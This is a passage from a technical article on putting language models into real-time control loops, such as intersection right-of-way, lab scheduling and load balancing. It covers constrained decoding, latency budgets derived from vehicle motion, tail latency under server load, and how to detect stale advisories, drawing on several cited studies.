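No Z_t is greater than 1, so masking can raise the probability of the correct answer but never lower it. In the example above, the probability of YIELD rises from 0.20 to 0.364. The same holds for greedy decoding. If the model would have written the correct answer without the mask, each token in that answer was already the most probable one, and the mask removes none of them.

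Nguyen and colleagues also tested the claim on open models. One task was to join the last letters of several names. Each model reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the final answer, with or without constraints. Constraints raised accuracy for all six models in this comparison, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

The proof is correct, but it treats an unreadable answer and a wrong one as equally bad. An unreadable answer triggers the fallback, while a readable wrong answer moves a car. If the fallback is safe, masking can increase both accuracy and danger. Masking also raised CLEAR from 0.30 to 0.545.

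Barazandeh and colleagues observed this effect in a simulated laboratory, with decisions around equipment outages and reserved resources. They compared two grammars, both of which let Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, choose to wait. One allowed any well-formed proposal, but a validator rejected proposals that were illegal in the current state, and the process kept waiting. The other allowed only legal actions.

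Barazandeh and colleagues scored the results by regret, the expected loss compared with the best available action. Restricting the model to legal actions increased regret by 0.55 without reasoning and by 0.17 with it. Sometimes the restricted model chose a legal but damaging action where the validator would otherwise have rejected its proposal, resulting in a harmless wait. They built the test cases to lie near the boundary between decisions, and they draw no general conclusion about constrained decoding. The result shows that the harm can occur, but not how often it would in ordinary operation.

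For an intersection, this is an argument for enforcing the three role names during decoding and leaving the rules about the state to a validator, provided that the fallback is safer than a guess. LIDSA's fallback gives every approach CLEAR, which may not be safer. An operator with its own server can also log Z for each role. A Z of 0.55 means that 45% of the probability was on words outside the schema, a warning sign that is missing from the finished answer.

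The strongest evidence of harm comes from small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 short problems each. The models answered each problem twice, once with a prompt asking for JSON and once with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer.

| | Prompt only | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct, readable or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
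| Correct and readable | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Fits the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The schema hardly changed the number of usable answers. It mainly turned failures that a parser would have caught into failures that the parser would accept. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the schema because it had done so badly with the prompt alone.

Ray's most quoted result should be read with more caution. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% of them right with the prompt alone and 48.0% with the enforced schema. Every entry fit the schema in both tests, so parsing errors did not cause the difference. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced an entry that fit the schema but gave the length as 180 minutes.

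This is hard to reconcile with the formula above. If the model's answers already fit the schema, the mask has almost nothing to remove and the answers should barely change. A loss of 43.5 percentage points suggests that the two tests differed in some other way. Constrained-decoding tools often fix details that a schema leaves open, such as spacing and field order, and this can make a small model produce text it would rarely write otherwise. All 104 incorrect entries had the wrong meeting length, the only field the schema defined as a number. Errors this concentrated look more like a problem with how the software handled that field than a general loss of ability. Ray doesn't isolate the cause but does report that SmolLM2's accuracy under one schema depended on which of two inference servers ran it.

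Chavan found the opposite for models of similar size, testing five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the items from a receipt. With constraints, every output fit the schema, and the four models that had made mistakes without them all became more accurate. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 98.6% with XGrammar and to 92.9% with Outlines. The two tools were tested on the same tasks with greedy decoding, so the gap between them is further evidence that the software affects the answer.

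The improvement came from fixing errors of form. Two models had written prices as text instead of numbers, and the constraint eliminated this error. Another task required one function call to search the web and a second to send an email. Qwen3 0.6B made only the first call, with or without constraints, because the schema required just one. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter schema could have forced Qwen to make a second call, but could not have ensured that the call made sense. With only 14 tasks, the exact percentages mean little, but the constraints clearly helped with form and not with content.

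Galeone and colleagues also found large losses under constraints. Qwen 2.5 7B gave correct, readable answers to 74.3% of the maths problems with a short prompt asking for JSON, and to 32.8% with an enforced grammar. However, the constrained test left the formatting instructions out of the prompt, a mismatch of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues criticise. Galeone and colleagues promote an alternative, a program that repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the model's errors. With this method and no constrained decoding, Qwen averaged 85.8%, though the average varied between runs.

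### Reasoning before answering in a fixed format

A language model does much of its reasoning in the text it writes, because each new token becomes input for the ones that follow. If the schema has room only for a role, the model writes its decision almost immediately. In Ray's tests, the answer-only schema reduced accuracy on two-step arithmetic from 32.2% to 5.3%. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues is consistent with this drop because it keeps the reasoning fixed, and they acknowledge that constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt.

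The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. The model can write freely until it produces an agreed marker, after which the software enforces the grammar. Alternatively, a second call can convert the finished reasoning into JSON, or the schema can include a text field for reasons. That field must come before the role, because otherwise the model is explaining a decision it has already made.

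Ray compared the methods on four small models:

| Method | Correct and readable |
|---|---|
| Prompt asking for JSON | 24.5% |
| Enforced schema, answer only | 26.8% |
| Enforced schema with a field for reasons | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning, then an enforced schema | 40.7% |

This comparison used only 20 problems of each type per model, and Ray treats it as design guidance rather than proof that the remedy always works.

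The improvement comes with slower answers. When Barazandeh and colleagues enforced a JSON schema on Claude Haiku 5.5, the median answer took 0.98 seconds without reasoning and 2.50 seconds with it. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in the extra time. When Qwen3-8B handled eight requests at once on a single graphics processor, direct answers had 7 tokens and took 2.6 seconds on average, while reasoning answers had about 1,360 tokens and took 39 seconds. Reasoning also brings back the risk of truncation, as one of the 72 reasoning answers reached its limit of 8,192 tokens.

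Whether reasoning is worth the wait depends on the decision. In the laboratory tasks, reasoning greatly improved Haiku's choices when time didn't matter. In the traffic-light tests by Zhang and colleagues, the newer chat models did best with the least reasoning. LIDSA's precedence rules are simple, so a current model may not need much reasoning to apply them. A tester can check this by running the same states with a direct answer, a short field for reasons, and free reasoning, and recording the errors and response times.

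### Readable diagnoses that understate the danger

*Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) tests language models on simulated jet engines that slowly wear out. A small neural network reads the sensors continuously and computes an anomaly score, which measures how far the engine has moved from normal behaviour. When the estimated risk crosses a threshold, the system asks a language model for a structured diagnosis, including the problem's severity.

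In a comparison of MiniMax-M2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the software could parse every diagnosis. In a larger set of 1,600 diagnoses, Wang classes 20 (1.25%) as safety-critical. In each, the model reported low or medium severity despite an anomaly score above 2.0, which could hide a failing component. Some of these ratings may have been reasonable, because the anomaly score doesn't always reflect the engine's actual condition, but a parser would have accepted all 20 without a warning.

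There may also be more than 20 safety-critical cases. Wang gives each diagnosis a quarter point each for citing at least two sensor readings, listing key indicators, giving a severity that matches the anomaly score, and stating a valid confidence. A score of 0.75 counts as good, so a diagnosis that understates the severity still passes if it gets everything else right. Wang looked for causes of failure among the 113 diagnoses that scored below 0.75 and found 99 with a mismatched severity. About 614 others scored exactly 0.75, and the published breakdown doesn't show how many of them lost their quarter point for severity. Wang also describes the 99 mismatches and the 20 safety-critical cases in almost the same words, without explaining how they differ.

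Software could catch these cases by comparing two values it already has, the anomaly score and the reported severity. Wang proposes a rule that would automatically escalate any low-severity diagnosis when the score is above 2.0. As worded, the rule would miss any of the 20 cases in which the model answered "medium".

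## How long an answer may take

A correct answer in the right format must also arrive while the cars can still act on it. The latency budget is the longest an answer can take and still be useful. It follows from the controlled system, which at an intersection means the cars' distances, speeds and brakes. If an engineer instead sets the deadline at the model's usual response time, the model will meet it, but the test won't show whether its answers arrive soon enough for the cars.

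### Deriving the budget from the road

Suppose the software first observes a vehicle at distance d from the stop line, and the decision must take effect before the vehicle reaches distance d*. At speed v, the budget is

B = (d − d*) / v

Choosing d* is the difficult part. In LIDSA, a vehicle becomes visible to the model 400 metres from the stop line, and the program starts enforcing roles at 200 metres. At 13.89 metres per second, the vehicle takes 14.4 seconds to travel between these two points, a period that Lakas and colleagues call the latency buffer.

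A vehicle can still carry out its role if it receives it later than that. The simulated cars brake at up to 4.5 metres per second squared, so a car at the speed limit needs 13.89² / (2 × 4.5) = 21.4 metres to stop. This stopping distance gives a second, looser time budget, and a third for the eastern car in the running example, which is already 120 metres from the line.

| Vehicle first observed at | Decision must take effect by | Budget |
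|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 200 m, where LIDSA starts enforcing roles | 14.4 s |
| 400 m | 21 m, the last point where a car can brake to a stop | 27.3 s |
| 120 m | 21 m | 7.1 s |

The eastern car has to let the ambulance through. If it keeps driving at the speed limit until the answer arrives, LIDSA's arithmetic gives these speeds:

| Delay | Eastern car's distance from the line | Speed the program sets |
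|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 m | 37 km/h |
| 2 s | 92 m | 34 km/h |
| 5 s | 51 m | 27 km/h |
| 7 s | 23 m | 17 km/h |
| 8 s | 9 m | Stop, but the car can no longer stop in time |

A two-second wait for the model's answer hardly affects how the car has to brake. If the answer takes 5 seconds, the car travels 69 metres in that time, more than half its distance to the line, and then has to slow down much more sharply. After 7.1 seconds it can no longer stop before the line, and the watchdog is the only remaining protection for the ambulance.

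The time limit at the same junction is therefore 14 seconds or 7, depending on where the vehicles are when the model first receives their state. A tester should use the shortest limit that occurs in practice. Both limits apply only if the right decision stays the same while the model works on it, and some decisions stop being right before the deadline.

### Where LIDSA's 5 seconds come from

Lakas and colleagues justify their 5-second limit by noting that a vehicle takes about 28 seconds to travel from the 400-metre mark to the stop line, and that the program calls the model every 20 to 30 seconds.

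The geometry alone doesn't require such a short limit. If the call goes out when the vehicle passes the 400-metre mark, an answer that takes 5 seconds arrives when the vehicle is at 331 metres, more than 9 seconds before enforcement starts. An answer that takes 14 seconds would also arrive in time.

The interval between calls is the bigger problem. A vehicle that passes the mark just after a call waits up to 30 seconds for the next one, and in 30 seconds it travels 417 metres, which takes it past the stop line. If vehicles arrive evenly over an interval of C seconds and the answer takes L seconds, the share that get a fresh answer before the 200-metre mark is

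(14.4 − L) / C

as long as C is at least 14.4 − L. With calls every 30 seconds and an answer in 1.6 seconds, about the average for LIDSA's model, that is 43%. An instant answer would raise it only to 48%. Calling every 15 seconds with the same model would raise it to 85%. To cover every vehicle with answers that take 5 seconds, the program would have to call at least every 9.4 seconds.

This is less of a problem than it appears, for two reasons. When the program recognises a conflict, it reuses the stored roles immediately, and at medium traffic it recognises nearly every conflict. Lakas and colleagues also write that the program sends queries when vehicles enter the 400-metre zone, though they don't explain how this fits with the 30-second timer. At high demand, the timer seems to have limited how often the program made calls. It made about 118 in the hour, and one every 30 seconds would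 be 120.

The 5-second limit probably comes from how long the models take to answer. In their discussion of limitations, Lakas and colleagues say they chose the 30-second interval to accommodate a realistic latency of 1 to 5 seconds. This is circular, because the interval is also the justification for the latency limit. They add that nobody has systematically studied the best interval. For the eastern car, with a budget of 7.1 seconds, 5 seconds happens to be a sensible limit, but that depends on the car being so close when it first appears in the model's input.

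The composite score has a related problem. Latency carries 40% of the total weight, and its part of the score is supposed to fall from full marks at 0 seconds to zero at 5 seconds. Kimi K2 averaged 5.18 seconds, so it could have scored 60% at most, yet its published score is 75.7%. A limit of 10 seconds would give almost exactly that score and would also match the other models' published scores. The ranking is the same with either limit. A sliding scale is a questionable choice because it rewards a model for answering in 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6, even if both are well within the time allowed.

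### Where the time goes

Latency from observation to action has seven parts:

1. **Observation.** Sensors and radio messages have to reach the software, which combines them into a state.
2. **Request preparation.** The software writes the prompt and waits for its turn to send it.
3. **Queueing.** The request crosses the network and waits for space on the server.
4. **Prompt processing.** The model reads the prompt. It handles many prompt tokens in parallel, so this is quick per token, but the time grows with the length of the prompt.
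5. **Token generation.** Each token of the answer has to wait for the one before it.
6. **Parsing.** A program reads the answer and checks it against the schema.
7. **Actuation.** The vehicle changes its speed.

Published latencies usually cover only the middle of this list. In the benchmark, LIDSA's calls take 1.59 seconds on average. The control program checks for finished answers once a second, which can add almost a second. Slowing the eastern car from 50 to 37 km/h at full braking takes another 0.8 seconds. The total is up to 3.4 seconds, and the call accounts for less than half of that.

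The clock should start at the observation, because the car keeps moving while the software prepares a prompt. In a simulated laboratory, Barazandeh and colleagues required Claude Haiku 5.5 to accept or reject a sample within 2.1 seconds. When they started the clock as they sent the request, 98.8% of the answers without reasoning were on time. In a second test, they started it when the measurement became available. Preparing the request and waiting between calls took a median of 4.6 seconds in this test, which alone made at least 96.5% of answers late, with or without reasoning.

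Much of that wait came from how the client software spaced out its calls, so a better client could avoid that part. But a tester who timed only the calls would have reported that the system was nearly perfect.

### How many tokens fit

Token generation is usually the part that an engineer can change most, by asking for a shorter answer. If the first token appears t₀ seconds after the clock starts, the model writes r tokens per second, and the answer has to be complete by s seconds, then an answer of n tokens is on time only if roughly

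n ≤ r(s − t₀)

In the LIDSA benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite generated 146.9 tokens per second and Kimi K2 generated 24.7. If the first token takes 1 second and the limit is 5 seconds, Gemini can generate about 588 tokens (146.9 × 4) and Kimi about 99. Both amounts are enough for a set of roles, but not for the kind of reasoning that Barazandeh and colleagues saw from Qwen3-8B, which averaged about 1,360 tokens.

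The road allows 14.4 seconds, but the program needs 1.8 of them to notice the answer and the car to slow down. That leaves 12.6 seconds, and Gemini has room for 146.9 × 11.6 = 1,704 tokens. Reasoning would fit if the call goes out when the vehicle reaches 400 metres. A deadline based on the models' usual response times would have ruled out reasoning unnecessarily.

Shorter answers may also be an easy way to save time. If the benchmark's speeds are output tokens per second over the whole call, Gemini's answers averaged about 234 tokens, while four roles in JSON need perhaps 30. The rest may be explanation, which the software could request later, when no car is waiting for a decision.

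### Why the average misleads

Suppose one service always takes 2 seconds, and another takes 1 second for 95% of calls and 21 seconds for the rest. Both average 2 seconds, and the second has the lower median, at 1 second. But at the intersection, the first always answers in time, while the second misses even the 14-second budget in one of every 20 calls.

High percentiles show delays that the median does not. In tests by Barazandeh and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 with low reasoning effort had a median latency of 2 to 2.5 seconds, but its 99th percentile was 8.6 seconds. High effort raised the 99th percentile to 14.2 seconds without detectably improving the decisions.

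A 95th percentile response time of 2.5 seconds does not show whether the slowest 5% of calls take 3 seconds or 30. The relevant figure for safety is the miss rate, the share of calls that exceed the time budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash was late on two of 67 calls. At that rate, three or four of the 118 calls in an hour of heavy traffic would be late.

To measure the miss rate accurately, the tester has to count calls that never return as misses, just as they stay in the total for the parse rate. The tester should time the whole path from observation to action, because the sum of the 95th percentiles for seven parts is generally not the 95th percentile of the total. The test also needs difficult states as well as easy ones, because a model that reasons tends to take longer on the difficult ones.

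### What a busy server does

Barazandeh and colleagues also tested how latency changes when a server gets many requests at once. They ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and sent it requests in bursts of 8 or 56. Six requests in each burst counted towards the result, and the rest were background load. An answer had to arrive within 45 seconds of the start of the burst.

The share of reasoning answers that were valid and on time fell from 79.2% with 8 requests to 1.4% (one answer out of 72) with 56, while the server's total output tripled.

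| Reasoning answers, averages | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start of burst to first token | 2.1 s | 10.0 s |
| Writing the answer | 37.3 s | 77.4 s |
| Total | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Tokens per answer | 1,359 | 1,430 |
| Tokens per second, one answer | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Tokens per second, whole server | 140 | 438 |

With a larger batch, the server produces more tokens per second in total, but each answer takes longer. This happens because each pass of the processor produces one token for every request in the batch, and a larger batch makes each pass slower. An operator who watches only the total would conclude that performance had improved, without seeing that individual answers had slowed down.

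The token rule explains most of the sharp drop in on-time answers. With 8 requests, the limit was 35.8 × (45 − 2.1), or roughly 1,500 tokens, and a typical answer fit. With 56 requests, the limit was 17.4 × (45 − 10.0), or roughly 600 tokens, but the median answer needed about 1,260. The rule, which is approximate because it uses average speeds and starting times, predicted that 11% of answers would be on time with 56 requests.

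The seven-token answers without reasoning all met the 45-second deadline, but their average latency rose from 2.6 to 14.2 seconds. At the intersection, that delay would take up nearly all of the 14.4 seconds and be twice the eastern car's budget. Most of the delay came before the first token, so a shorter answer would not have helped.

The number of requests arriving together seems to affect the speed of these short answers far more than whether the other requests involve reasoning. In a separate test, Barazandeh and colleagues kept the burst at 56 requests and switched 42 of the background requests from direct answers to reasoning. The direct answers they were monitoring slowed by only 0.15 seconds on average.

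Bursts are a harsh test. When the researchers simulated 56 laboratories working at their ordinary pace, with the model's reasoning turned off, the processor was never fully loaded. But control systems can easily create bursts by accident. If 56 intersections share a server and all call it on the same 30-second tick, they create the same burst twice a minute. Spreading the calls evenly would give the server one about every half second, with no drawback. An operator should test with the largest number of simultaneous requests the server will get.

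### When reasoning slows the whole loop

Some control programs wait for a late answer. They discard no answers, but a late answer delays the next observation, so the system gets fewer decisions.

Chauhan and Pendyala (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, measured this in a data centre. HAProxy is a load balancer, a program that distributes web requests over several servers. In their test, every third server returned an error for 5% of its requests. A language model read the traffic figures every 10 seconds and could reduce a server's share of the traffic or take it out of use. Each run lasted 600 seconds, enough for 60 decisions. They tested 15 open-weight models and compared the results with those of the same load balancer without a model.

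| Setting | Tokens per decision | Time between decisions | Decisions completed, of 60 | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, no reasoning | 157 | 10 s | 60 | 86.6% |
| The same models, reasoning | 1,546 | 12 s | 50 | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 166 | 10 s | 60 | 88.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 689 | 10 s | 60 | 88.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high effort | 3,428 | 18 s | 27.5 | 74.0% |

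The figures are medians. With reasoning turned on, 73% of the runs fell behind the 10-second cycle, and so did every GPT-OSS run at high effort. Chauhan and Pendyala conclude that high effort did worse because the controller checked the servers less than half as often, so it found faults later and reconsidered its decisions less often.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the slower cycle, which would have required running the low-effort setting at 18 seconds per decision too. If that setting had also dropped to around 74%, the slower cycle would be the cause. The experiment covered only one interval, one random seed and one type of processor, and a faster processor would have changed the point at which the cycle starts to run late.

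Runs with reasoning ended with exactly the right servers out of use 38.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% without it, although the models changed their decisions more often along the way. The faults in this test were permanent, so a slow controller was at less of a disadvantage. At an intersection, where the situation changes within seconds, losing one decision in six would probably do more harm.

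Two details of the setup, separate from the model's reasoning, affected the delay. The software calculated each server's error rate over the previous two minutes, so a "current" observation was already partly out of date when the model received it. After the model chose its actions, the software called it again for a written rationale, apparently while the actions were still waiting in a queue. A system used at an intersection should send the action before requesting the rationale.

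### Fast enough and still wrong

Current models can answer quickly in air traffic control. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in the radio conversation from a real sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay. The models received the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time and could write up to 256 tokens in reply. Median reply times ranged from 0.26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, running on a local processor, to 1.74 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6, accessed over the internet.

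These figures don't show whether the models would meet a deadline. Ghazanfari and colleagues set no deadline, and they report the median and the middle half of the latencies but not the slowest replies. The times also leave out speech. A real controller has to speak an instruction, and the pilot has to understand it, before the aircraft turns, and this can easily take longer than writing the instruction.

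The main weakness was the content of the replies. Another language model graded them from 1 to 5, giving about 4.1 for the use of call signs and 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who regraded a sample scored correctness about a point higher, but also ranked it lowest. In one case, a model told an airborne aircraft to taxi. Part of the problem was that the models had no radar picture, which neither speed nor prompting can supply. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models outside the control loop.

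The fastest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also among the worst, scoring 1.89 overall compared with 3.13 for GPT-5.4. Once a model comfortably meets the time limit, extra speed has no benefit, and an operator does better to use the spare time for a more accurate model.

### Decisions in a single token

If the time limit is very tight, the answer can be cut to a single token. *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this from the software company Salesforce. The method adds as many as 500 reserved tokens, which have no fixed meaning, to a model's vocabulary. The prompt lists the options and assigns a token to each, for example one for "north and south go first" and another for "east and west go first". The software allows only the listed tokens and stops the model after one.

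The model needs extra training to work this way. During that training, Dai and colleagues kept shuffling which token stood for which option, so that the model had to use the descriptions instead of memorising what each token meant. An operator can then change the options by editing the prompt.

They compared the result with general-purpose models at choosing the right action for each of 587 messages to a customer service agent. They sent requests to all models one at a time through the same interface.

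| Model | Accuracy | Median latency |
|---|---|---|
| Koa-decision, based on GPT-OSS 20B | 85.5% | 0.53 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | About 1.0 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.7% | About 1.6 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.1% | About 4.0 s |

Consistent latency is at least as useful as low latency. Koa-decision's 95th percentile was 0.63 seconds, only a tenth of a second above its median, and its medians for three different tasks were within 3 milliseconds of one another. A model that writes free text can't be this consistent, because its latency depends on how much it writes. TypeSafe's Jev was almost as fast in the only live-conversation comparison outside customer service, with a median of 0.55 seconds, so the advantage seems to come from answering with a single token rather than from anything special about Koa-decision.

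At an intersection, one token could stand for a complete set of roles. The 81 possible sets fit within the 500 tokens, and the software could leave out every set that sends two conflicting vehicles into the junction. But the prompt would have to describe all the remaining sets, which would add processing time, and models tend to become more sensitive to the order of the options as the list grows. Accuracy also depends slightly on which token stands for which option. When Dai and colleagues randomly reassigned the tokens ten times on a task with 30 options, accuracy varied between 59.2% and 63.4%, so an operator should choose one assignment and test the system with it.

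The method does not let the model reason before it decides. How much this worsens decisions depends on the model. In laboratory tests by Barazandeh and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average regret of 0.268 when it answered directly and 0.057 when it reasoned first. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, had a regret of 0.062 without reasoning, though on a different set of cases. If there is no time to reason, a stronger model may offset most of the increase in regret.

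The tests of Koa-decision also have little to do with control, since they covered classification of text and video. The system's training examples were all in English, which lowered accuracy in other languages. Dai and colleagues say they don't intend it for high-stakes automated decisions.

Limiting the answer to a single token also does not shorten the time before that token. Prompt processing still takes longer for longer prompts, and the main latency figures come from a server that handled one request at a time. When 56 requests arrived together, Qwen3-8B's seven-token answers took 14.2 seconds on average, and almost all of that wait would have remained with one-token answers.

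## When an advisory is out of date

A time limit alone can't catch stale answers, which were right for the observed traffic but are wrong by the time the software applies them. Some decisions go out of date within a second, and others stay right for minutes.

### Latency, age, deadline and validity

An answer's age is the time since the observation it is based on. Age keeps increasing while the software uses the answer, whereas latency is fixed once the answer arrives. A deadline sets a fixed limit on either one. A decision is valid if it is acceptable for the traffic at the moment the software applies it, and its validity horizon is how long after the observation it stays valid.

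Suppose two ordinary cars approach from the north and the east, and the model gives the eastern car CLEAR. The answer takes 1 second, and the program applies it 2 seconds after the observation. During those 2 seconds, an ambulance pulls out of a side street onto the northern road, 100 metres from the junction. The answer was quick and correct for the observed traffic, but it now sends the eastern car across the ambulance's path.

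In another case, an ambulance is 400 metres away to the north and a car is 390 metres away to the east. The answer takes 12 seconds, far longer than LIDSA's 5-second limit. By then both vehicles are about 180 metres closer, but the ambulance should still go first, and neither vehicle has reached the 200-metre mark where the program starts enforcing roles.

| | Latency | Age when applied | Within 5 s | Still valid |
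|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance appears from a side street | 1 s | 2 s | Yes | No |
| Ambulance is 400 m away from the start | 12 s | 13 s | No | Yes |

Communications engineers use the term "age of information" for the time since the source generated the latest update to arrive, as *Information Latency* (2026) explains. The survey *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) criticises this measure as a guide to control. Engineers usually take the age when an update arrives, not when the system acts on it, and the age says nothing about whether the state has changed in a way that matters. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) proposes a measure that grows only while the receiver's information is wrong:

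Δ(t) = f(t) × g(X(t), X̂(t))

X is the true state and X̂ is the receiver's estimate of it. The penalty g is zero while the two match, and f grows with the time since they last matched. For a right-of-way decision, g should be zero as long as the roles are still acceptable. If an ambulance moves from 150 metres away to 149, the estimate is slightly wrong but the roles are still acceptable.

A test can't show whether an advisory is out of date if the situation doesn't change while the model answers. According to *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), most test environments for language model agents either never change during a task or pause while the model reasons. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests based on video games. If the game pauses while the model decides whether Mario should jump, he can't run into an enemy during the delay. LIDSA's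 benchmark of 20 fixed scenarios has the same limitation.

### Replaying old decisions against later states

Shraga and colleagues measured how often decisions go out of date in five simulated systems: a wireless sensor network, a cloud resource manager, a self-repairing online marketplace, an image-recognition service that switches models as its load changes, and a job dispatcher. In their setup, a controller proposes an action and a language model approves or rejects it before it runs. They define K as the delay between observation and action in control steps, rounded up, so a delay of 2 seconds with a control period of 0.25 seconds gives K = 8. Response times vary, so K also varies in a real system.

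Their replay test holds the action fixed while the state moves on:

1. Run the simulator and record the state and the proposed action at every step.
2. Take the action from step t, and use a fixed rule to check whether it was acceptable in the state at that step.
3. Apply the same rule to the same action in the state recorded K steps later.
4. Compare the two verdicts.

Each rule limits one number. In the sensor network, for example, packet loss must not exceed 10%. Because the action and the rule stay the same, only the change in the system can alter the verdict. However, the later states come from the original run, so the replay doesn't show how the system might have developed differently if the action had really been delayed.

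The study reports three rates, each with a different denominator. In a hypothetical example, a controller proposes 100 actions, 60 of which are acceptable at first. Eight steps later, 12 of those 60 are no longer acceptable, and 3 of the other 40 have become acceptable. A language model had approved 50 of the 60 acceptable actions, including 10 of the 12 that became unacceptable. It had also approved 10 of the 40 that were unacceptable at first, one of which became acceptable.

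| Rate | What it counts | Out of | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict change | Verdicts that change in either direction | All proposed actions | 15 / 100 = 15% |
| Approval expiry | Acceptable actions that become unacceptable | Actions that pass and are acceptable at first | 12 / 60 = 20%, if all acceptable actions pass |
| Invalidity at use | Actions that are unacceptable when used | All actions the model approved | 19 / 60 = 32% |

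The 32% counts two kinds of error. Ten of those 19 approvals expired, but the other nine were wrong from the start, so a faster model wouldn't have prevented them.

After eight steps, the proportion of actions whose verdict had changed was lowest in the job dispatcher, at 5.3%, and highest in the sensor network, at 48.4%. The length of a step varies between systems, so these figures don't show which system's verdicts change fastest. In the marketplace, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a quicker answer would help. In the sensor network and the cloud simulator, it was near 48% after one step and barely changed after that. This is close to the 50% expected if each verdict were a separate coin toss. Cutting the delay from eight steps to one achieves almost nothing in such systems.

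### Estimating how long an approval lasts

Shraga and colleagues propose a rule called the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which estimates an approval's validity horizon from two numbers:

horizon = margin / recent change per step

The margin is the distance to the limit. The recent change is a running average, updated at every step as 0.1 times the latest change plus 0.9 times the old average. Changes in either direction count. The horizon has a maximum, so it can't grow indefinitely when little is changing. If the approval is older than the horizon, or the margin is zero or negative, the fallback runs instead.

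The two jammed approaches from the earlier SHARE example had pressures of 160 and 154. If the tolerance for SHARE is 20, the difference of 6 leaves a margin of 14. Each standing car adds 1 to its approach's pressure every second, so with eight cars on one approach and seven on the other, the difference grows by 1 per second. The horizon is therefore 14 seconds. The shield would accept SHARE if the observation behind it was 8 seconds old and reject it if the observation was 15 seconds old.

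This would be a guarantee if the formula used a known maximum rate. If the difference can never change by more than b per step, it can't use up a margin m in K steps as long as K × b ≤ m. The shield instead uses a recent average, which reacts slowly. Suppose the difference starts growing by 4 per second. After one second the margin is down to 10, but the average has risen only from 1 to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. The shield then allows 7 more seconds, even though the margin will last only 2.5 seconds at the current rate.

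A sudden change can make an advisory out of date without warning. If the front car in the longer queue drives off after waiting 30 seconds, the pressure there falls from 160 to 130. The difference in pressure between the queues jumps to 24, so SHARE is immediately wrong.

The table shows the approval expiry rate after eight steps with no age check, with each half of the formula alone, and with the full shield.

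| System | No check | Margin only | Recent change only | Full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 0.0% |
| Cloud simulator | 24.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Marketplace | 13.8% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Image recognition | 6.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Job dispatcher | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Using the margin alone gives the best expiry rate, but a rule that rejected every action would also score zero, so the rate means little without a measure of how well the system still works. The study reports such a measure only for the sensor network, where the average reward was −960 both with no check and with the full shield, and −1050 with the margin alone. In this one system, at this one delay, the shield removed the expired approvals without measurably lowering the average reward.

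Shraga and colleagues used the fixed rule instead of a language model to issue approvals in this experiment, so that every failure would be due to the passage of time and not to a mistaken approval. They separately replayed the approvals of four language models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the sensor network, 11.5% to 36.8% of approvals, depending on the model, were invalid eight steps later, including those that were wrong from the start. The shield was designed to work with a language model's own approvals, but they left that test to future work, so its benefit there is unknown.

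The study also omits an obvious alternative to the shield, which is to check the limit again just before the action runs. The software the shield needs to compute the margin could do this, and for a limit on one number it takes almost no time. An estimated horizon is more useful when no newer observation is available, or when an action takes several seconds and has to remain acceptable throughout.

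### Fixed limits and fading advice

The simplest rule discards every answer older than a fixed age. In the sensor network it had the worst average reward of all the rules, −1200. The comparison is unfair, though, because every approval in that test was eight steps old, so a fixed limit could only accept or reject all of them. The −1200 is probably the fallback's reward when it runs all the time. Real response times vary, so a fixed limit would reject only the late answers. The rule's real weakness is that it ignores what has changed, so a 5-second limit accepts a 2-second-old CLEAR even if an ambulance has just appeared.

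Another option is to let advice lose influence gradually. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, did this with a delivery robot on urban sidewalks. Five times a second, a fast planner proposes a set of paths and scores them. A language model that can read images picks the best path, but over a mobile network its answer takes 1.5 to 3 seconds, and by then the planner has proposed new paths. The software therefore favours the new paths that most resemble the model's choice. The weight of this preference shrinks with the age of the advice:

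w = e^(−age / τ)

With τ set to 5 seconds, as on the real robot, advice has 55% of its original weight after 3 seconds and 37% after 5. The software ignores advice older than 5 seconds.

On five real routes, a human operator had to take over 3.49 times per 100 metres when the planner worked alone. When the robot followed the model's chosen path until the next answer came, takeovers rose to 8.15, so acting on stale advice was worse than having no model. The best version with fading advice needed 0.87 takeovers per 100 metres.

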